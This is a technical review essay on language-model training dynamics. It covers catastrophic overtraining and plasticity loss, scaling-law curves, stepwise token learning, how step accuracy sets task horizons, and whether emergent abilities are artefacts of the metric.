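| 1 billion | | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Larger models can train on more tokens before the decline begins, but on fewer tokens per weight. By the formula, a model with ten times as many weights can train on only 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline. A developer who scales up weights and tokens in proportion would therefore eventually reach it.

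The formula makes this conclusion look more certain than it is. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so it is only 1.7 standard errors from 1, the value that would keep tokens per weight constant. The measured onsets also change unevenly with model size. The model with 53 million weights took nine times as long to reach onset as the one with 12 million, though it is little more than four times as large.

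The last two rows also extrapolate far beyond the models tested. A model with 7 billion weights is 22 times larger than the largest model tested. Changing the exponent by one standard error, while still passing the line through the middle of the data, changes the estimate for the 7-billion-weight model from 9 trillion tokens to about 5 or 15 trillion.

### Overtrained models

Some evidence comes from larger models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoints had kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

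Springer and colleagues instruction-tuned checkpoints of an OLMo model with 1 billion weights. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its performance was similar to that of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this decline catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

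Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They trained small models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate that fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by about ½ × (size of the change in the weights)² × curvature, where curvature measures how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move away from where pretraining left them. In the invented example below, each further stage of pretraining lowers the loss but doubles the curvature.

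| Stage of pretraining | Loss before fine-tuning | Damage from a full-sized change | Loss after a full-sized change | Loss after a half-sized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.04 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 0.08 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.35 | 0.16 | 3.51 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 0.32 | 3.62 | 3.38 |

The fourth stage of pretraining does more harm than good with the full-sized change. Halving the change cuts the damage to a quarter, and longer pretraining helps again. But a smaller change may not be enough to learn the new task, so lowering the learning rate doesn't always avoid the problem.

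### Forgetting or loss of plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a form of plasticity loss and note that it agrees with their formula, which predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. But the damage shown in the table is forgetting, and a model could lose more of its old abilities without learning the new task any more slowly.

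Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their models with 30 million weights on six datasets, each time choosing the learning rate that worked best for the new task. With enough pretraining, forgetting eventually got worse on four of the six datasets, while performance on the new task got worse on only two.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, go further and argue that overtrained models are more plastic, because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. They attribute this to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. If the loss near its minimum is ½κx², where κ is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηκ.

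With curvature κ = 10 and learning rate η = 0.3, each step multiplies x by −2, so the network bounces further from the minimum each time. With η = 0.1, it reaches the minimum in one step. A high learning rate therefore keeps a network out of sharply curved regions, and lowering it lets the network settle in them. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this rule holds for language models, since their training is noisier and uses other optimizers.

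Watts and colleagues' results support the link to curvature. They pretrained models with a method that favours flatter regions of the loss, then fine-tuned them on code. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 with this method, compared with 0.5 without it, for the same performance on code. Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay during pretraining also reduced forgetting, even when they made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning.

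The same mechanism can't easily explain the Vietnamese results, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in each block. The two effects probably have at least partly different causes, so the apparent agreement on the onset only weakly supports the formula.

### What changes inside the network?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured three changes that might slow learning. The first is the share of dormant units, neurons whose average activity is at most 1% of their layer's average. The second is the share of attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly over the text or fix it on very few tokens. The third is the average size of the weights. Each change matched the decline in some models but not in others.

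| Change | How it might slow learning | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant units | Part of the network contributes very little | With 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant | With 12 million, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but learning kept getting worse |
| Degenerate attention heads | The heads no longer pick out useful information | With 106 million, heads with evenly spread attention became more common before the decline | With 12 million, they became more common only after it |
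| Growing weights | An update of the same size changes a large weight proportionally less | Average weight size tended to rise over training | With 106 million, it fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles while learning got worse |

Several causes may operate at once, or all three changes may be symptoms of something else. Measuring the changes during training can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't show what would happen if a researcher prevented one of the changes.

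### Remedies

Dohare and colleagues reset a tiny fraction of the least-used units to new random weights at every step. This method, continual backpropagation, kept their image classifiers learning well throughout the long series of tasks. A penalty on large weights also worked well in many cases, as did Ash and Adams's Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise. Some standard techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the loss of plasticity worse.

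For language models, the simplest option is stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update. The usual setting is 0.1, which removes 0.01% of each weight per step at a learning rate of 0.001. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different weight decay settings, then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks.

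Stronger weight decay during pretraining gave better results after fine-tuning, sometimes even when it made the pretrained model worse. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved reasoning scores after fine-tuning. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best weight decay was 1.0.

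These scores measure how well the models did after fine-tuning, not how fast they learned, so part of the benefit could come from a head start. Also, 140 tokens per weight is less than a tenth of the 1,800 at which the onset formula predicts a decline for a model of that size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stronger weight decay would delay or prevent the decline.

Resetting a network too much can erase useful learning. *FIRE* (2026) tested resets during continued pretraining of language models. Resetting all the weights gave no improvement over keeping the pretrained ones, even when the pretrained model had lost plasticity. A partial reset worked better.

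Keeping old data available may also prevent loss of plasticity. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past examples and processed them with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Loss of plasticity disappeared in their tests. They suspect that in-context learning is responsible.

### Why longer pretraining can still help

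In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, longer pretraining made later RL faster. One reason may be that their models never trained long enough to show a decline. The onset formula predicts that the decline starts at about 71 billion tokens for their smallest RL model (20 million weights) and 1.3 trillion for the largest (680 million), but they pretrained these models on at most about 52 billion. They stopped pretraining their mathematics model (1 billion weights) at 200 billion tokens, about a ninth of its predicted onset.

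The later task probably matters too. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese partly because they expected the other eight languages to help little with it, which makes a small loss of plasticity easier to see. Solving chess puzzles depends heavily on what a model learns from chess games, so the benefit of further pretraining could outweigh a loss of the same size.

Other cases of harm also depend on scale or on the match between the two stages. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on text hurt small models when Python data was plentiful. Hu and colleagues' models benefited less from initial training on brackets when it went on too long. In both cases the earlier training helped under other conditions, so whether a single experiment shows a benefit or a harm can depend on when it stops.

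The onset formula would put some widely used models past the point where decline begins. Springer and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the formula predicts an onset at about 10 trillion. Even if that is right, the model might still learn new tasks at least as well as one with far less pretraining. For another 240 billion tokens after its onset, the model with 27 million weights still learned Vietnamese slightly better than it had after its first cycle.

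Repeating the chess experiment with longer pretraining would take less compute. The model with 20 million weights would need only a few times as many tokens to go well past the point where later learning is predicted to start slowing. If RL kept getting faster with more pretraining, the decline found with Vietnamese would not be a general limit on later learning. If RL slowed down, the speedup that Shen and colleagues measured would be temporary.

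## Why does improvement slow down within a training run?

Improvement slows from early on in ordinary training runs, while loss of plasticity appears late, if at all. Even if a language model never sees the same text twice, its loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which looks like the opposite of compounding.

### The shape of the curve

The slowdown is regular enough to predict. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential formula for it in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published a simpler one in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives the simpler formula as:

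L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited data.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted this formula to the 2022 results and found B = 2,144 and β = 0.367. The table shows what those values imply for the data term.

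| Training tokens | Loss due to limited data | Average fall per extra billion tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.06 | |
| 10 billion | 0.46 | 0.067 |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.0029 |
| 1 trillion | 0.08 | 0.00012 |

Halving this part of the loss always takes about 6.6 times as many tokens. In each row, an extra billion tokens lowers it by about 1/23 as much as in the row above.

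The formula compares separate runs of different lengths. But *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) notes that training time is proportional to the amount of data if the batch size is fixed and the model sees each text only once. Under those conditions, a power law in data is also a power law in training time.

The exact formula is less certain than the slowdown. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted each model size separately, β was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla law is least accurate for small models with a lot of data and large models with little. They raised the sum of the model-size and data terms to a fitted power, which lets extra data help larger models more. This cut the average error in predicting the largest of their own runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on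 another team's runs the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

Videau and colleagues also estimated the value of an extra token directly from the measured losses, without assuming either formula. It fell roughly as D^−1.3, so with ten times as much data, each extra token was worth about a twentieth as much.

### Many sudden steps can make a smooth curve

A network's loss curve can be smooth even if the network doesn't learn each skill gradually. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network learns many unrelated skills at once. Each example contains a code for one skill and a string of 32 bits. The network must determine whether the number of 1s among three of those bits is odd or even, and each skill uses a different set of three. The frequency of skill k is proportional to k^−(1+a), so a larger a makes later skills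 rarer.

In their simplified model, the network's strength at each skill is the product of two weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a skill improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Every skill follows the same S-shaped curve, but a skill that appears a hundredth as often as another takes 100 times as long to learn. Skill k appears with frequency proportional to k^-(1+a), so the time needed to learn it is proportional to k^(1+a).

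The table shows the result for a = 1, assuming each skill is learned all at once. Learning the first skill takes one unit of time.

| Training time | Skills learned | Examples that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% |

The first skill accounts for 61% of the examples, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%. The early drops in the loss are therefore visible, but the later ones are so small and numerous that they blend into a smooth curve. In general, the loss falls as t^(−a/(1+a)), or t^(−1/2) here.

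Nam and colleagues fitted this model to a two-layer network trained on one skill, and it predicted when the network would learn each of five skills. In a small transformer, the learning times also grew as k^(1+a). Five skills are too few to produce a smooth curve, and the two-layer network took longer to perfect each skill than the model predicted. The skills in the model don't affect one another, so it explains how learning can slow down when earlier skills give no help.

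### Weak features and the limits of depth

Features can also differ in strength, meaning how much they affect the correct answer. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) analyzed targets that are sums of many features, with feature k weighted by k^−γ. A feature half as strong needs four times as many examples to stand out from the noise. If γ is above ½, feature k therefore needs about k^(2γ) times as many examples as the first.

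If γ = 1, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, the same rate as in the table above. Defilippis and colleagues proved that no method can recover the features at a faster rate, however much computing power it uses, so the slowdown in this setting comes from the data rather than from a weakness of gradient descent. This rate holds only while weaker features remain to be detected. After that, the error falls faster, in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

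The proofs assume normally distributed inputs and a two-stage training procedure. The models are "hierarchical" only in the sense that some features are stronger than others; no feature builds on another.

*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) added a layer of composition. In its main example, each feature combines pairs of inputs. With d inputs, methods with fixed features need more than about d⁴ examples, while a layer-by-layer method starts to find features at about d². Dandi and colleagues' artificial task showed a similar reduction.

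Depth greatly reduces the number of examples needed to learn every feature, but feature k still needs about k^(2γ) times as many as the first, so the error falls at the same rate as before. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved this error rate for γ above ½ only when the output is a plain weighted sum, and conjecture that it holds more generally.

### Single tokens in real language models

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in ordinary language models. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. The loss on a given token tended to drop at about the same time in runs with different random seeds.

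The drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. The loss on many tokens dropped early, and fewer and fewer tokens followed later, roughly according to a power law. Wang and colleagues combined the distribution of drop times with one average drop shape and closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell.

Some of that agreement is guaranteed, because the overall loss is the average of the token losses. The experiment also shows that timing alone explains most of the curve's shape, but it doesn't establish why the model learns some tokens late. They might depend on rare patterns, on weak ones, or on other skills that the model has to learn first.

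Researchers also disagree about whether the data cause the power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent from measurements of how quickly correlations between words in text weaken with distance and how much each additional word of context helps predict the next one. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* instead attributes the slowdown to optimization. When a few next tokens are much more likely than the rest, the gradients shrink as a power law, and the loss falls with an exponent of ⅓ regardless of the details of the data.

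The measured exponents are close to that value. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) obtained 0.34 from the same 2022 results that gave 0.367 above. Wang and colleagues' token curves are weak evidence against the optimization account, because they drop and then level off instead of following power laws. But an S-shaped fit could miss a slow decline after the main drop, so both causes may contribute.

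### A race between reuse and rarity

In Nam and colleagues' model, learning one skill never helps with learning another, though it might in a real network. The following illustration, which is not a result from any study, adds such reuse to their model. Skill k still has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), but earlier skills now divide its learning time by k^g. Learning it therefore takes time proportional to k^(1+a−g), and the number of skills learned grows as t^(1/(1+a−g)).

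The formula applies only when g is below 1 + a. Otherwise, the network would learn the later skills before, or at the same time as, the earlier ones they are supposed to build on. The table uses a = 1.

| Strength of reuse (g) | Time to learn 10 skills | 100 skills | 1,000 skills | Skills learned by time t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | t^½ |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | t^⅔ |
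| 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | t² |

With g = 0.5, reuse makes the hundredth skill ten times faster to learn, but learning still slows down. The first 10 skills take 32 units of time and the next 90 take 968, so the average time per skill rises from about 3 units to 11. Learning slows because each skill is rarer than the one before, and reuse doesn't speed up learning enough to offset that.

With g = 1.5, the first 10 skills take 3.2 units of time and the next 90 take only 6.8. If C in the growth equation is the number of skills learned, φ is g − a. Learning accelerates only if g is greater than a, meaning reuse grows faster than rarity. Even then, φ stays below 1 wherever the formula applies, so growth is slower than exponential.

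In the Random Hierarchy Model, too, reuse saves a great deal of data, but each new level still takes more data than the last. By contrast, the network that learned ten visual tasks faster and faster was given them one at a time, so it never had to wait for rare examples. Reuse may therefore be easier to see when researchers choose the order of tasks than when a network learns from ordinary text.

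### An early break in the loss curve

Rarity would produce a steady slowdown, but language models also slow down more abruptly early in training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues call this loss deceleration in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained six models with 14 million to 472 million weights and also analyzed the published loss curves of two larger OLMo models. When loss is plotted against training steps with both on logarithmic scales, each curve looks like two straight lines, the second much shallower than the first.

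In their own models, the break came after about 4,600 to 6,000 steps (2 to 3 billion tokens), far earlier than the predicted onset of plasticity loss in the Vietnamese experiments. The percentages below come from the fitted slopes.

| Weights | Loss at the break | Fall in loss per doubling of training, before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 11% | 0.9% |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 14% | 1.6% |
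| 472 million | 3.16 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 18% | 3.6% |

The fit assumes that the loss could eventually reach zero. If some of it can't be removed, that alone would flatten the curve on this kind of plot, though the bend would probably be more gradual.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the break to what they call zero-sum learning, in which gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. To measure it, they compared each token's loss at one step with its loss after twice as many steps. They then calculated the average size of the changes, ignoring whether the loss had risen or fallen, and the share of those changes that cancelled out:

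net change in loss = average size of change × (1 − share cancelled)

During the slowdown, the average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, while the share cancelled rose from 50% to 95%. The net improvement therefore dropped from about 0.375 to 0.025, a factor of 15. Smaller changes account for a factor of 1.5 and increased cancellation for a factor of 10.

In this kind of interference, an update that helps the model predict some tokens makes it worse at predicting others, whereas in the domino effect one task delays another by taking up the available updates. In the illustration above, interference would act like a negative g, with earlier learning making later skills slower to learn.

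### What causes the cancellation?

Mircea and colleagues traced the cancellation to the gradients of individual tokens. The gradients were already strongly opposed at the start of training, and their opposition peaked around the time of the break. After the break, each token's loss changed almost exactly as its gradient predicted, so opposed gradients led directly to opposed changes in loss.

They also tested whether updates were overshooting, which can happen when the loss curves steeply around a minimum. The curvature along the updates peaked before the break and then fell, so overshooting is an unlikely explanation for the slowdown.

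However, the gradients of individual examples cancel out at any minimum of the average loss. Suppose the same opening words lead to "mat" in half of the texts and "floor" in the other half. Once the model gives each word a probability of one half, any update that improves one prediction worsens the other. We would therefore expect some cancellation in any network that has already made the improvements its examples have in common. Mircea and colleagues' measurements show how progress slows, but not why the gradients become so opposed while the loss is still far from its minimum.

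A stronger test would reduce the cancellation directly and check whether learning speeds up. The paper's optimizer experiments hint that it might. In a model with 144 million weights, the AdEMAMix optimizer typically produced less cancellation after the break than the standard optimizer, and the loss fell slightly faster. But changing the optimizer also changes other things about training, so the reduced cancellation may not be what sped up learning.

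Larger models usually reach a lower loss before the break, and most of this advantage is already present after 32 steps. They also improve faster after the break, with less cancellation between tokens. Averaged over all the weights, the tokens' gradients are more opposed in larger models, but these models also have more weights on which many tokens' gradients agree, so there are more ways to improve some predictions without harming others.

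### What a slowing loss curve rules out

If the removable part of the loss falls as a power law, its reciprocal rises as a power law. With β = 0.367, the reciprocal's φ is about −1.7. Cubing the reciprocal raises φ to about 0.1, so the same run appears to accelerate slightly. But no power can raise φ to 1, so a power-law loss curve rules out exponential or faster growth within the run when capability is measured by any power of the reciprocal.

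A flattening loss curve doesn't rule out compounding in the number of skills learned. In the illustration, the removable loss falls as t^(−a/(1+a−g)), so it flattens in all three rows of the table, including the one where skills accumulate faster and faster. In that row, later skills arrive more quickly, but each affects so few tokens that the loss still falls more and more slowly. Stronger reuse gives the loss curve a larger exponent without making it bend downwards.

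The loss exponent also can't distinguish the effects of reuse from those of rarity. The removable loss falls as t^−0.37 both in a network with a = 0.58 and no reuse and in one with a = 0.3 and g = 0.48, but skills arrive more and more slowly in the first network and faster and faster in the second.

Counting how many examples of each skill a network needs would show whether it reuses earlier skills. In Nam and colleagues' model, which has no reuse, the network needs the same number of examples for every skill, and rarer skills take longer only because their examples appear less often. With reuse, skill k would need k^g times fewer examples than it does without reuse. Researchers would also have to measure how quickly skills become rarer, because reuse alone doesn't make learning accelerate.

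Equal falls in loss may also bring different gains in ability. Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints of the two OLMo models that had the same loss. On several ability tests, the model with 1 billion weights, which had passed its break, usually did better than the one with 7 billion, which had not. The slow improvement after the break may therefore add more ability per point of loss than the fast improvement before it. Loss may be even less directly related to task horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete.

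Developers can also make examples of a rare skill more common in the training data. When Yang, Guo and colleagues did this with word endings, their model learned them with far less training. Wang and colleagues tried a more general approach, giving more weight to texts whose tokens the model was about to learn, and the loss fell 11% faster. Part of the slowdown therefore comes from the mix of training data, which developers can adjust as the model learns.

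## Can slowing gains in accuracy produce fast-growing abilities?

One mistake can ruin the rest of a long task, so a model needs many correct steps in a row to complete it. A small change in the accuracy of each step greatly changes its chance of doing so. Even slowing gains in accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

### From step accuracy to task length

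Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and the model never repairs a mistake. It then completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. Its task horizon at 50% success is the length at which this probability equals 0.5:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p = 0.99, the horizon is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it is about 693 steps. An extra 0.9 percentage points of step accuracy makes the horizon about ten times longer.

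Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argued that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The table shows the step accuracy needed each time the horizon doubles.

| Step accuracy | Gain in accuracy (points) | Errors per 1,000 steps | Task horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | | 10 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 5 | 138 |
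| 99.75% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 277 |
| 99.875% | 0.125 | 1.25 | 554 |

When p is close to 1, the horizon H is about 0.69/(1 − p), so it doubles each time the error rate halves, even though each halving adds less accuracy than the one before.

How fast the horizon grows therefore depends on how quickly errors halve. If they halve every 1,000 training steps, the horizon grows exponentially. But if they fall as a power law, as the removable part of a language model's loss does, each halving takes several times as much training as the last. With the exponent of 0.367 from the Chinchilla results, ten times as much training would make the horizon only 2.3 times longer, so its growth would slow too.

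### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep going on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn, it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

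Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, took this test without any intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%.

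Larger models kept going for more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although neither model family had more than four sizes. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only add two. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just old mistakes carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

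Accuracy on turn 100 was still below its starting level in the smaller models when the history contained no errors, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect under the same conditions, but their accuracy also fell when Sinha and colleagues added errors to the history. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

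Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The RL may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors. The test also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped them treat each turn separately.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers reasoning models could add in a single turn with at least 80% success. Of the models from 2025 that they tested, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the formula gives step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. So an 18-fold difference in length corresponds to a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy, although this conversion ignores any checking the models did along the way.

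### Where the formula fails

Self-conditioning means that p falls during a run, so a horizon calculated from the first few steps is too long. Self-correction has the opposite effect. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, which raises the horizon from 69 steps to about 693.

A longer horizon can therefore come from better checking as well as from more accurate steps, but checking is not easy to add. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their totals on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window (the most text a model can take in). The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

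The steps in real tasks also vary widely in difficulty. If a model can't do one essential step at all, greater accuracy on the others won't help it finish. The running-total task avoids this problem because its steps are all much the same. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on the running-total task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Combining skills learned separately

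Similar arithmetic applies when a task needs several different skills at once. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, leaving out some of the combinations. The models learned to draw missing combinations that differed from the training images in one property before those that differed in two. They began to draw small blue triangles, which differed in two, rather suddenly at around the 40th pass through the data.

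Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct. When they used an additive score for the same images, progress looked smooth. They explain the difference with a simplified model in which a task needs n component skills. Here p is the chance of learning a missing skill in one training step, not the accuracy of a step in a task. If the network learns each skill independently and never forgets one, its chance of having all n after t steps is

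P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table shows the result for p = 0.05 and n = 5.

| Training steps | Chance of having one given skill | Gain | Chance of having all five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Between steps 20 and 60, the chance of having all five skills rises from 0.11 to 0.79, although the network learns no individual skill any faster than before. Once it has four of the skills, learning the fifth completes the set, but having those four doesn't make the fifth easier to learn.

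In the actual experiment, multiplication only partly explained why the combined score rose so late. The separate scores showed that the network learned to change colours much later than it learned the other properties, which kept the combined score low until near the end.

Okawa and colleagues also suggest that long training could lead to an "explosion of capabilities". In their formula, the number of skills a network has a 50% chance of combining is about 5 after 40 steps and 10 after 53, and keeps doubling about every 13.5 steps. But this doubling requires every skill to be equally easy to learn. If later skills are rarer, as in Nam and colleagues' model, the number grows much more slowly.

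### Does a lower loss bring larger combinations?

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, link combinations of skills directly to a model's loss. They assume that understanding any passage requires a fixed number of skills, k, drawn at random from a large set. They test understanding with multiple-choice questions, such as whether "they" refers to the councillors or the demonstrators. They also assume that errors on these questions closely follow the removable part of the model's loss.

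Suppose each passage uses k random skills and a model fails on 10% of passages. Because the skills are mixed at random, the failures can't be concentrated on too many of them, so the model must be reasonably competent at most skills. Now suppose its loss halves and it fails on only 5% of passages. If we join the passages into random pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a failure. Each pair uses 2k random skills, which we can also view as k random pairs of skills. The guarantee that held for single skills at the higher loss therefore holds for pairs of skills at the lower loss. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four skills.

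Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, halving a model's excess loss takes about ten times as much data and ten times as many weights. In their example, a model is competent at each of 10,000 skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be competent at most sets of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such sets, so the model could have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training.

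Whether this growth speeds up depends on what we count. The size of the sets grows more and more slowly, because each doubling takes ten times as much data as the one before. The number of possible sets grows faster and faster, from 10^4 to 10^8, 10^16 and 10^32, but still more slowly than exponentially. On average, it doubles every 7 billion tokens between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, and every 34 billion between 100 billion and 1 trillion.

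The theory assumes the scaling law, so it can't show that known skills make new ones faster to learn. Its guarantee covers most combinations of skills, and only in text like the training data. A model can learn a particular combination long after it learns the parts. For example, the OLMo model that Yang, Guo and colleagues studied needed more than a trillion further tokens to combine word endings it could already recall.

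Arora and Goyal's theory predicts gradual improvement, but a similar theory in Nayak and Varshney's *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) predicts sudden jumps. Nayak and Varshney link two skills if the skills occur together often enough in the training data and the model has learned their prerequisites. They assume that a model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can also combine A with C.

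In a large random network, linked groups stay small while skills average fewer than one link each. At an average of two links, about 80% of skills belong to a single group. The ability to combine most skills would therefore appear over a narrow range of compute. This would be a real change in the model, but the prediction depends heavily on the assumption about A, B and C, which the word-ending results give some reason to doubt.

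### Are sudden abilities artefacts of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric.

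Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, because an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. When they instead measured how much of each answer would need to change to be correct, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size.

They also added more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so a short test can miss early progress completely.

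Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests with 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. That share alone is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used each metric. Their check on Google's LaMDA models is more convincing. On tasks where multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared when they instead used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

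In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match often measures what people want. For example, an answer of 37 is no use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. He also noted that people could not yet use smooth measures to predict when the exact-match score would rise. On one task, writing words in phonetic symbols, even the loss curve bent sharply.

The exam results in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, described earlier, are further evidence against a pure metric explanation. Models of three sizes began to do better than chance at about the same pretraining loss, 2.2, on two sets of mathematics problems as well as on the exams. Their Brier score on the exams, where lower is better, had been improving before that point, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. With four options, a model that confidently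 picks one at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

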